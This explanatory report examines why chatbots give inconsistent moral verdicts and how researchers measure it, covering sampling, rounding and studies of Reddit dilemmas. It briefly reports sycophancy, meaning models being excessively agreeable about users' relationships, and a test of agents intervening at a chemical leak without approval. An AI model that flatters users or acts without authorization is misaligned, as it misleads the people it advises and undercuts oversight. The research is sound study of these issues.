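# Inconsistent moral advice from chatbots and its effect on users

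## Why a chatbot can answer the same moral question differently

On December 14, 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, three researchers in Germany and Denmark asked the chatbot several versions of one question, including "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They changed the wording slightly each time and began a new conversation for every attempt. Some answers argued for the sacrifice, and others argued against it just as fluently. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) kept six answers, three on each side, to show to volunteers in an experiment, and printed two of the contradictory ones in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*.

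ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. When someone asks a moral question, the model writes a new answer instead of looking up a stored opinion. Its verdict on what is right, such as whether a sacrifice is justified or who is at fault in a quarrel, can therefore change from one answer to the next. Two people with the same problem can get opposite advice, and neither has reason to suspect it because each sees only one conversation.

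For many requests, such as a recipe, it hardly matters if a chatbot words its answer differently each time, but Krügel and colleagues hold that a moral adviser has to give the same advice on the same issue to count as reliable. They add that people often fail this standard too, because morally irrelevant differences in how someone describes a case can lead them to contradictory conclusions.

### The two kinds of dilemma behind most of the evidence

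The question from December 2022 is the core of the trolley problem, which philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both versions trade one life for five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, tend to accept the sacrifice in both versions. Kantian ethics forbids using a person merely as a means, which rules out the push but is less clear about the switch.

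Trolley cases are convenient to test because they are short and have two clear answers. They are also famous. Krügel and colleagues point out that a company can easily train a chatbot to recognize the trolley problem and respond to it with care, but that everyday dilemmas are too varied and subtle for that.

For everyday dilemmas, researchers have turned to r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on the website Reddit. People there describe a conflict from their own lives (a quarrel with a roommate, a family falling-out) and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with one of five standard labels. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, translated the labels into more neutral categories:

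| Forum label | What it stands for | Neutral category |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | Narrator at fault |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | Other party at fault |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | All at fault |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | No one at fault |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict |

The researchers collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, choosing recent ones to lower the chance that the models had been trained on them. The posts are much closer than the trolley problem to what people bring to a chatbot, and as in a chatbot conversation, only one side tells the story.

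Many such conflicts have no single right answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with grading criteria by experts in moral philosophy, includes the case of someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a sign of care, and who wonders whether to force it down. A thoughtful adviser could defend either choice, so it is hard to call any one verdict a mistake. Two contradictory verdicts on the same case are much easier to spot, because no one has to decide which is right.

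### How many people ask

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Keeping only one conversation per user left about 639,000, and roughly 6% of those were requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do. Of these requests, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Ethics was a separate, smaller category, but a question such as whether to cut off a sibling is a moral one whichever category it is counted in.

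ChatGPT has far more users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from 2025, reports 700 million a week. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, or more than 47 million a day.

Surveys give a similar impression. In May 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of online American adults use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of that group, 38%, or about one in ten online adults, had asked it for personal advice in the previous six months. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten of all American adults use AI for emotional support. None of these sources counts moral dilemmas specifically, so the number of people who get a moral verdict from a chatbot is uncertain, though it is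 clearly in the millions.

### How an answer comes about

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process step by step. The model processes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's question, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate component, the decoder, then selects a token. Usually it draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20% is chosen about one time in five. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

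A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which makes the highest-scoring option more likely to be drawn, and a high temperature narrows them.

Suppose a chatbot has to answer a dilemma with one word, "right" or "wrong", and the score for "right" is higher by exactly 1. With only two candidates, softmax reduces to a short formula for the probability of "right" at temperature T:

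p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T))

This gives "Right" a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead uses greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, in this case "Right".

We can use the same numbers to calculate how often two users would receive opposite verdicts. At temperature 1, the probability that one gets "right" and the other "wrong" is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. At temperature 0.5, it is 21%. So a model can be much more likely to give one verdict than the other and still contradict itself in a large share of cases.

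The gap between the scores matters as much as the temperature does, and random selection produces the most disagreement when the scores are close. If "right" led by 3 instead of 1, it would be chosen 95% of the time at temperature 1, and two users would get different verdicts only 9% of the time. With no gap, both verdicts are equally likely at any temperature above zero.

Researchers who test moral verdicts do not all use the same temperature. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used 0.7 for a set of simulated workplace dilemmas. In the two-word example, those settings would give the favored verdict 92% and 81% of the time, respectively. Libert and colleagues report that temperature alone can change the rate of violations by AI agents by up to 48 percentage points.

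### How an early word commits the rest

A chatbot often gives its verdict only after several paragraphs, by which point it has made hundreds of random draws to choose its words. Most affect only style, but a few may determine the rest of the answer, because each new word depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with "I understand why you were hurt" is likely to reach a different verdict from one that opens with "Consider how this looked to your sister".

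*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses the term "forking tokens" for points in a text where swapping one token for another likely one can change the outcome. In its simplest example, a story begins with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship. The paper hypothesizes that similar forks occur in ordinary answers.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes two solutions by a small model to the same school arithmetic problem. Both begin with "There are 4 friends". One continues with a comma and later leaves out the child whose birthday it is. The other continues with "invited", counts the birthday child and gets the right answer. The second solution came from a deliberate adjustment inside the model, not from chance, and the paper offers its cases only as illustrations. Still, a chatbot giving moral advice might similarly use an early phrase that leads it to overlook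 one of the people in the conflict.

Anthropic uses this momentum when it tests new models. Its researchers take a real conversation in which an older version of Claude flattered the user, and give it to the new model as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes it harder for the new model to change course, which Anthropic compares to "steering a ship that's already moving".

Many current chatbots also write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is made of tokens like any other text, so responses to the same question can diverge there too, sometimes well before the user sees a word.

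### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, a setting that switches off the random draws and should make the answers identical, word for word.

The answers can differ because of how computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts that huge number, it returns 0, because rounding removed the 0.1. It returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

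A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same question can therefore get very slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token scores highest if the top two scores are close.

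*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which two computer setups ranked the next word differently while answering the same question. Where the two answers first differed, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, therefore chose "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second.

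Thinking Machines measured how far the effect can go. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 went on to say that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 wrote "New York City". When the researchers replaced the software with a version whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. (Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the timing of parallel computations inside the chip. Thinking Machines argues that this plays no role when a model is merely answering questions.)

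It is harder to say how often this happens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small model, both on its own and in four different batches. Only one of the four batches produced a different text, starting at the 58th token. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) changed the number format used for the computer's arithmetic, and the outputs diverged for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. However, changing the number format is a much cruder intervention than running the prompt on a busy server.

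These experiments compared texts, not moral verdicts, and two texts can differ in many places while giving the same advice. Rounding can reverse a verdict only if it changes a close choice between words that affects the conclusion. For someone using an ordinary chatbot, the random draw probably causes more variation than rounding does.

Chat apps normally don't let users set the temperature; that setting is in the programming interface for software developers. The operator picks one setting for everybody and has reason to leave some randomness in, since greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, as Hydari and Iqbal note. Users also can't control the batch size or the type of chip.

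### What else differs between two users

Two people who type the same question into the same app usually don't give the model the same input. The model first receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users typically do not see. This prompt can differ between products and change over time. Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations and add parts of it to the input. Others fetch web pages, which change. Hydari and Iqbal class these differences as a separate source of variation, because the call to the model "is not actually repeated under the same conditions".

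Some users add instructions of their own. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 28% of people who use AI socially or emotionally had told their chatbot how to treat or respond to them, and 16% had given it personality traits. A chatbot told to be supportive may well judge a family quarrel differently from one told to be blunt.

A chatbot's advice can also change noticeably when the company replaces the model behind it. Companies do this regularly, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that they may do it without announcing the change or renaming the model. Anthropic reports that when people asked about their relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Someone who asked about a partner in the spring and again in the summer might have received a franker reply the second time, even if nothing in the relationship had changed.

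### Which changes count as inconsistency

A chatbot is not always at fault when it changes its verdict. For example, a woman might ask whether she was wrong to skip her brother's wedding because he had refused to invite her husband. One could do three things with her question.

A chatbot can give different verdicts when it receives exactly the same prompt more than once. Each answer, produced without any memory of the earlier ones, is called a run, and the variation in verdicts across runs is called resampling variance. This variance comes from random draws and, to a lesser degree, from rounding.

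Wording variance is a change in the verdict caused by a morally irrelevant change to the question, such as moving the wedding from Saturday to Sunday or replacing "skip" with "stay away from". Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent this. The model computes its scores from the whole text, so a new word anywhere in the question can shift them. If the shift gives the other verdict the highest score, greedy decoding will select it every time.

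A chatbot may also answer differently because the facts in the prompt have changed. If the user adds that the husband started a fight at the last family party, a different verdict may be reasonable, and a chatbot that never took such information into account would be a poor adviser. Only rerunning the same prompt, or rewording it in a way that makes no moral difference, can reveal inconsistency.

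Libert and colleagues built this distinction into their experiments. In one scenario, an AI agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak and has to decide whether to intervene without approval. The researchers worded the case in five ways, and a model's verdict should be the same for all five. They also made the leak more harmful in five steps, from a contained breach to a spill that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. As the harm grows, a model may switch from waiting to intervening at some point, but it should not switch back and forth.

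It is hard to decide which differences between cases are morally irrelevant. The switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem involve the same number of deaths, so a strict utilitarian could call it inconsistent to approve of one and condemn the other. A Kantian would say that the two cases differ in the one respect that matters morally. Most people also distinguish between them, so it would be odd to fault a chatbot for doing the same.

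Everyday stories raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their altered Reddit posts, and both found the core conflict intact in every one. But some alterations add relevant information about the narrator. A sensible person might assign more blame after reading the added sentence "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." A changed verdict in that case is much weaker evidence of inconsistency than one that follows a change to an irrelevant detail such as the weather.

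In their December 2022 test, Krügel and colleagues reworded the question and started a new run at the same time, so the chatbot's contradictory answers could have come from the wording, from chance or from both. To separate the two, researchers would need to send the identical prompt several times, measure how often the verdict changes, and then measure how much more often it changes when the wording does.

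## How inconsistency is measured

Suppose many people ask a chatbot, in exactly the same words, whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and 80% of the answers are for reporting and 20% are against. Most measures of inconsistency turn a split like this into a single number, which would be 32%, 52%, 0.72 or 0.31 here, depending on the measure.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

The easiest number to interpret is the chance that two users get opposite verdicts. If p is the share of runs that end in "for", this chance is

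2p(1 − p)

For the exam question, the chance that two users get different verdicts is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. With two possible verdicts, this chance can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when both are equally likely. With more than two, it is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the verdicts' shares, since each square is the chance that both users get that verdict.

This number does not measure how serious the disagreement is. On the five Reddit labels, a change from "narrator at fault" to "all at fault" counts as much as a change to "other party at fault", although only the second clears the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also record whether a changed verdict switches the narrator between blamed and not blamed.

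Self-agreement is the share of dilemmas on which all runs give the same verdict. For a single dilemma with two possible verdicts, the chance that n runs all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With three runs, the chance that all the answers to the exam question agree is 0.512 + 0.008, or 52%, so about half of all three-run tests would miss this chatbot's inconsistency. Ten runs would all agree only 11% of the time, so a self-agreement score means little unless we know how many runs it is based on.

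A test of three runs is especially likely to miss a rare verdict. If a chatbot answers "for" 95% of the time, all three runs will agree 86% of the time, even though one in twenty users receives a different verdict. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that verdict at least once.

Normalized entropy uses the whole spread of verdicts. If K is the number of verdict categories and pₖ is the share of runs in category k, the formula is

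NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

The result is 0 if the verdict never changes and 1 if all categories are equally frequent. The same answers to the exam question score 0.72 with two categories but 0.31 with five. With five categories, an equal split between two of them scores only 0.43. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each post 15 times and used five categories, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from a yes-or-no test.

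| Share of runs "for" | Two users get opposite verdicts | Three runs all agree | Normalized entropy, 2 categories | Normalized entropy, 5 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 32% | 52% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 10% | 86% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Entropy also comes out too low on average when there are few runs. Three runs of the exam question give either a unanimous result, with an entropy of 0, or a two-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.92. The average over many such tests is 0.44, below the true 0.72. The share of disagreeing pairs among the three runs does average out to the correct 32%.

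### Separating the effect of wording from chance

To test the effect of wording, researchers change the prompt and measure the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from a reference verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the most common verdict from three runs of each original post as the reference, and dropped 40 posts on which the three runs gave three different verdicts.

A flip rate on its own is misleading because some verdicts would have changed anyway. Suppose 80% of answers to the exam question are "for", and rewording the question doesn't change that share. The majority of three reference runs will be "for" in 90% of tests, and a new run will contradict the majority 26% of the time. If the rewording instead lowers the share of "for" to 60%, the flip rate is 42%, but only 16 of those percentage points come from the wording.

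Researchers therefore compare flip rates with a noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when nothing in the prompt has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree. For the exam question that would be 48%, which is higher than both the 26% from the useless rewording and the 42% from the one that worked. So a flip rate below this kind of floor is weak evidence that the wording made no difference.

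*Jagged Judges* (2026) estimates the floor more directly. It runs the same prompt ten times, then ten more times with a different string of 64 random characters added to the system prompt each time. It also swaps the order of two opposing arguments. None of this gives the model new information, so the resulting changes in its answers can serve as a floor for tests in which someone argues with the model.

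*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' answers to identical prompts collected days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Comparing answers over time also captures the effect of any changes the company made to the model in the meantime, which ten runs in a row would miss.

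Libert and colleagues subtract the noise instead of comparing against it. They ran each of their five wordings 100 times at every level of harm and calculated how much the share of runs in which the agent acted varied between wordings. Some of that variation is luck. If the true share is 80% under every wording, the shares from 100 runs will still typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The researchers remove this part with the formula

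variance due to wording = observed variance − p(1 − p) / n

where n is the number of runs per wording, and they set negative results to zero. For example, if five wordings gave 70%, 76%, 80%, 84% and 90%, the standard deviation would be 7.6 points before the correction and 6.5 after it. In their own tests of nine leading models, the share shifted by up to 99 points between wordings at the same level of harm. This means that a model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another.

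A model that chooses between two options at random under all five wordings would get a perfect stability score, because its share would be 50% each time. Libert and colleagues therefore score decisiveness separately and mark a model down when its share is close to 50%. By this measure, a model that always waits for a human is fully decisive.

### Agreement that comes from a lopsided set of verdicts

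Two runs can also agree simply because one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two sets of ratings, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave each verdict as often as before but ignored the individual cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected.

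Two chatbots can have different kappas even if both answer "for" 80% of the time over a large set of dilemmas. If the first has an 80% chance of answering "for" on every dilemma, its verdict doesn't depend on which dilemma it receives. Two of its runs agree 68% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. If the second always answers "for" on the same 80% of the dilemmas and always "against" on the rest, its kappa is 1.

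Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all ratings are the same. One of the two reviewers who checked van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 100 altered posts said that every alteration had changed the intended feature, and the other said so for 98. They agreed on 98% of the posts, but kappa was 0.00 because the agreement expected by chance was also 98%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is a good reason to report the percentage agreement alongside kappa.

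### Two early measures for moral questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models and supplied much of the method for later work on moral consistency. Each scenario in its survey, MoralChoice, offers two actions. In 687 scenarios the right choice is obvious, as when a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or hit them. In the other 680 it is not, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. The researchers presented each scenario in six forms, using three question styles and both orders of the two actions. They ran each form five times for the obvious scenarios and ten times for the hard ones.

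They then averaged the six results to estimate how likely a model is to choose an action when the form of the question is unknown. The entropy of this average is the marginal action entropy. It can be high for two reasons: the model may be undecided whatever the form, or it may be sure of itself each time but change its mind with the form. To distinguish these, Scherrer and colleagues calculated the average entropy within a single form and a second score, question-form consistency:

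QF-C = 1 − average over forms of KL(verdicts under that form ‖ verdicts averaged over all forms)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. If all forms have equal weight, the scores fit together exactly:

marginal action entropy = average entropy within a form + (1 − QF-C)

The first term on the right is resampling variance and the second is wording variance. If the exam question gets an 80/20 split under every form, the marginal entropy of 0.72 is all resampling variance and QF-C is 1. If there are five forms and the chatbot always answers "for" under four of them and always "against" under the fifth, the marginal entropy is still 0.72, but it is all wording variance and QF-C is 0.28.

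In the survey, this distinction helped explain why some of the smallest models looked uncertain even about obvious cases. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under each form but changed their answers when the question style or the order of the options changed. Small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain under every form. On the hard cases, seven models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, had an average marginal entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80/20 split.

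These models are long outdated, but the method is still useful. Its main weakness is that researchers have to choose which forms to include and how to weight them. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different choices could lead to different conclusions. Their six forms are all variants of a multiple-choice question, and most people don't ask for advice that way.

A model can evidently do much better on a consistency test without becoming a better adviser. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself as judge. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of the hard scenarios in MoralChoice, down from 14.3%. But in 44% of everyday conflicts it still sided with the narrator whichever side told the story, compared with 45% before, and its accuracy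 at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The other early measure uses free text instead of multiple choice. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and collected answers from 11 models. For every answer, a model wrote a "rule of thumb", a short principle the answer seems to follow, such as "you should not lie to friends". A separate program turned each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the rules for the same question in pairs. The score, Semantic Graph Entropy, combines the average similarity of the rules with how evenly that similarity is spread among them. Higher scores mean more consistency. The researchers also calculated the score directly from the answers.

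GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had the highest score, 0.681, and GPT-4's scored 0.641. What these figures mean for a user is unclear, because they measure similarity of meaning and not how often the advice changes. Two answers that reach the same verdict for different reasons can get a low score. "You should report a friend who cheats" and "You should not report a friend who cheats" may score too high because they share almost all their words.

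To check the measure, Bonagiri and colleagues asked people whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. The score based on rules had a correlation of 0.59 with these ratings, while the older measures they tried on the same rules had correlations between 0.41 and 0.53. The score based on rules still leaves about two thirds of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

Bonagiri and colleagues also varied the temperature. Higher temperatures made the answers less consistent when the researchers repeated the identical question, but made almost no difference when they paraphrased it. They conclude that inconsistency is an intrinsic property of the models. A more cautious reading is that, for these models and this score, changes in wording already caused so much variation that random sampling added little.

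### Ratings under role-play

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured ratings instead of verdicts. They told each of 15 models to play 100 characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test with 30 questions about topics such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Answers range from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each character, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

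Moral robustness describes how stable the ratings are while the character stays the same. The researchers take the standard deviation of the ten ratings, average it over all characters and questions, and divide 1 by the result:

R = 1 / average standard deviation

If a model answered every question with a 4 in 80% of runs and a 5 in the other 20%, the standard deviation would be 0.4 and R would be 2.5. If the minority answer were 0 instead of 5, R would fall to about 0.6. Unlike entropy, R depends on how far apart the answers are.

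Moral susceptibility (S) is how much the ratings differ between characters. For each question, the researchers calculate the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings. S is the mean of these standard deviations over all 30 questions.

Robustness (R) ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap looks large because calculating R involves dividing by a very small number. DeepSeek's ratings typically varied by 0.3 points on the rating scale and Claude's by 0.01. The scores also depend heavily on temperature, which was 0.1 in the main experiment. R grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so a score is only meaningful when reported with its temperature.

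Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04, and was almost uncorrelated with robustness. It is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because a model that plays a strict traditionalist and then a rebel is supposed to give different answers. The index is more relevant to users who give their chatbot a personality and then ask it for moral advice.

### Contradictions between the reasons

Two answers can conflict even if neither gives a clear yes or no. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to detect such conflicts with formal logic. They wrote four dilemmas:

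- whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia, who keeps asking for her dead husband
- whether to spend a library budget on busy branches or share it with small ones
- whether to fund palliative care for 10 children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year
- whether to fire a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules

Each dilemma had three prompts written in the spirit of deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, three in the spirit of utilitarianism, and three in the spirit of virtue ethics, which looks at a person's character. The prompts did not name the theories. Three models each answered all 36 prompts once, giving 108 answers.

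AI agents and human annotators then translated each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. The researchers compared the three answers in each set two at a time, looking for statements that could not both be true. In the library case, for example, Llama first wrote that giving money to smaller branches was the morally correct decision, which the translation recorded as an obligation. In another answer, it wrote that favoring the busy branches could be justifiable. If funding the smaller branches is obligatory, favoring the busy ones cannot be permissible, so the pair counts as a contradiction.

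The paper's headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. This comes from the dementia case with the deontological prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Adding up the results for all the cases gives a much lower rate of 19 pairs out of 108, or 18%:

| Contradictory pairs | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
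| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| Total | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

Even the 18% is hard to interpret, because the prompts in a set differ by more than their wording. In the dementia case, one prompt is about whether it is morally correct to lie to the mother, while the other two are about telling her the truth. Each prompt also includes its own argument, such as that lying violates a universal duty. One of the utilitarian library prompts includes the claim that splitting the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. A utilitarian should take that into account, so a different answer to that prompt may be correct.

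Some of the contradictions also look doubtful. In one answer about the dementia case, Llama wrote that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that the choice depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, while considering long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the first statement describes a state of affairs and the second describes an obligation. Most readers would probably see the same noncommittal advice twice. The 78% includes this pair, since all three of Llama's pairs in this set counted as contradictory.

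The employee case is a better example. One answer from Llama was that firing may be the only correct option if the company values strict rules, and another was that it is crucial to explore alternatives first. The paper describes this pair as a contradiction, yet it lists no contradictions for Llama in that part of its results.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so there is no baseline for random variation, and some of the conflicts could have appeared between two runs of the same prompt. The models are also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and leading chatbots are much more capable. The approach is promising because it can find conflicts that a count of verdicts would miss, but the 78% figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots contradict themselves.

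### What can distort the results

Many of these tests make a model choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot that would normally explain both sides of the exam question may then pick one almost at random, which would count as an inconsistency even though no user ever sees it. Forced choice can also hide differences, since two answers "for" reporting the friend might differ on whether to talk to them first or go straight to the principal. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models answer freely, about a fifth of the responses contained no verdict.

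Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals. Scherrer and colleagues instructed models not to refuse and left out invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer in any run of a form, they assigned each action a probability of 50%, so a model that always refused would look the same as one that chose at random. Costa and colleagues dropped a character from a model's results if the model left even one question unanswered, so the models' scores do not all cover the same characters.

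Free text avoids forced choice, but researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, usually with another language model. If that model got 10% of answers wrong at random, a chatbot that always answers "for" would seem to give two users opposite verdicts 18% of the time. For the chatbot in the exam example, the figure would rise from 32% to 38%.

Real error rates can be higher than that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people and a small GPT model sort the same 59 answers into the five Reddit categories. The two people agreed on 68% of the answers, but the model's labels matched one person's on only 48% and the other's on 56%. The model labeled 40% of the answers "no verdict", about twice as many as the people did. It was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether an answer blames the narrator, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90.

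A model used as a judge can also be inconsistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a small model decide which of two arguments was better, and swapping the arguments' order changed its preference for about 30% of pairs. For a larger model, the figure was about 10%.

Some tests are too small to show that a model is consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reworded ten scenarios and found that five current models each kept their verdict on nine or ten of them. The paper describes the models as highly robust, but it gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. A model that kept its verdict on all ten could still have a true rate of changing its verdict of about 25%.

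Easy dilemmas can make any model look consistent. No sensible rewording will get a modern chatbot to approve of running over a pedestrian, so a test made up of such cases would find almost no flips. Most tests mix easy and hard dilemmas, and the average flip rate depends on the proportions. If the verdict never changes on half the dilemmas, and the other half split 80/20 like the exam question, two users will get opposite verdicts 32% of the time on the hard half, where people are most likely to want advice, but only 16% of the time across the whole test.

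## How often verdicts change on a repeated run or a retold story

A chatbot usually reaches the same verdict when it is given an everyday dilemma twice in the same words. Its verdict changes much more often when someone retells the story from another point of view or changes the instructions for judging it. The best evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

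The four models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, all now well over a year old. Each model judged every original post three times, and a random 200 posts 15 times. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. The four models judged each version once, adding about 129,000 verdicts.

### The same post again

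GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the posts, Claude for 93.8%, Qwen for 90.2% and DeepSeek for 86.6%. The models ranked in the same order in the test with 15 runs, where the average normalized entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek.

These figures make the models look slightly less consistent than two users would find them, because when one run out of three differs, only two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two people who sent the same post would have received different verdicts about 3% of the time from GPT-4.1 and 9% of the time from DeepSeek.

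Many of these differences are also mild, such as a change from "narrator at fault" to "all at fault". In the repeated runs, 45% of the changed verdicts changed whether the narrator was blamed. At that rate, two users who submitted the same story would get opposite answers to "Was I wrong?" roughly 1% to 4% of the time.

### Retelling the story

The 11 altered versions fall into three groups:

- **Surface edits** remove a minor sentence, change an irrelevant detail or add an irrelevant sentence, for example about the weather.
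- **Persuasive cues** make the narrator look worse (self-blame, disapproving friends, an admission that this has happened before) or better (self-justification, supportive friends, a claim that the other party always behaves like this).
- **Point-of-view changes** either keep the first person but remove every trace of Reddit, or retell the story in the third person with the narrator as "the main person".

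The table shows how often the verdict changed. The last three rows cover changes to the elicitation protocol, meaning the instructions and answer format used to request a verdict.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical runs disagree (noise floor) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
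| Persuasive cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Changed point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Verdicts changed 7.5% of the time after surface edits, such as a different description of the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this within the range of random variation, because verdicts differed across three identical runs for 8.3% of posts.

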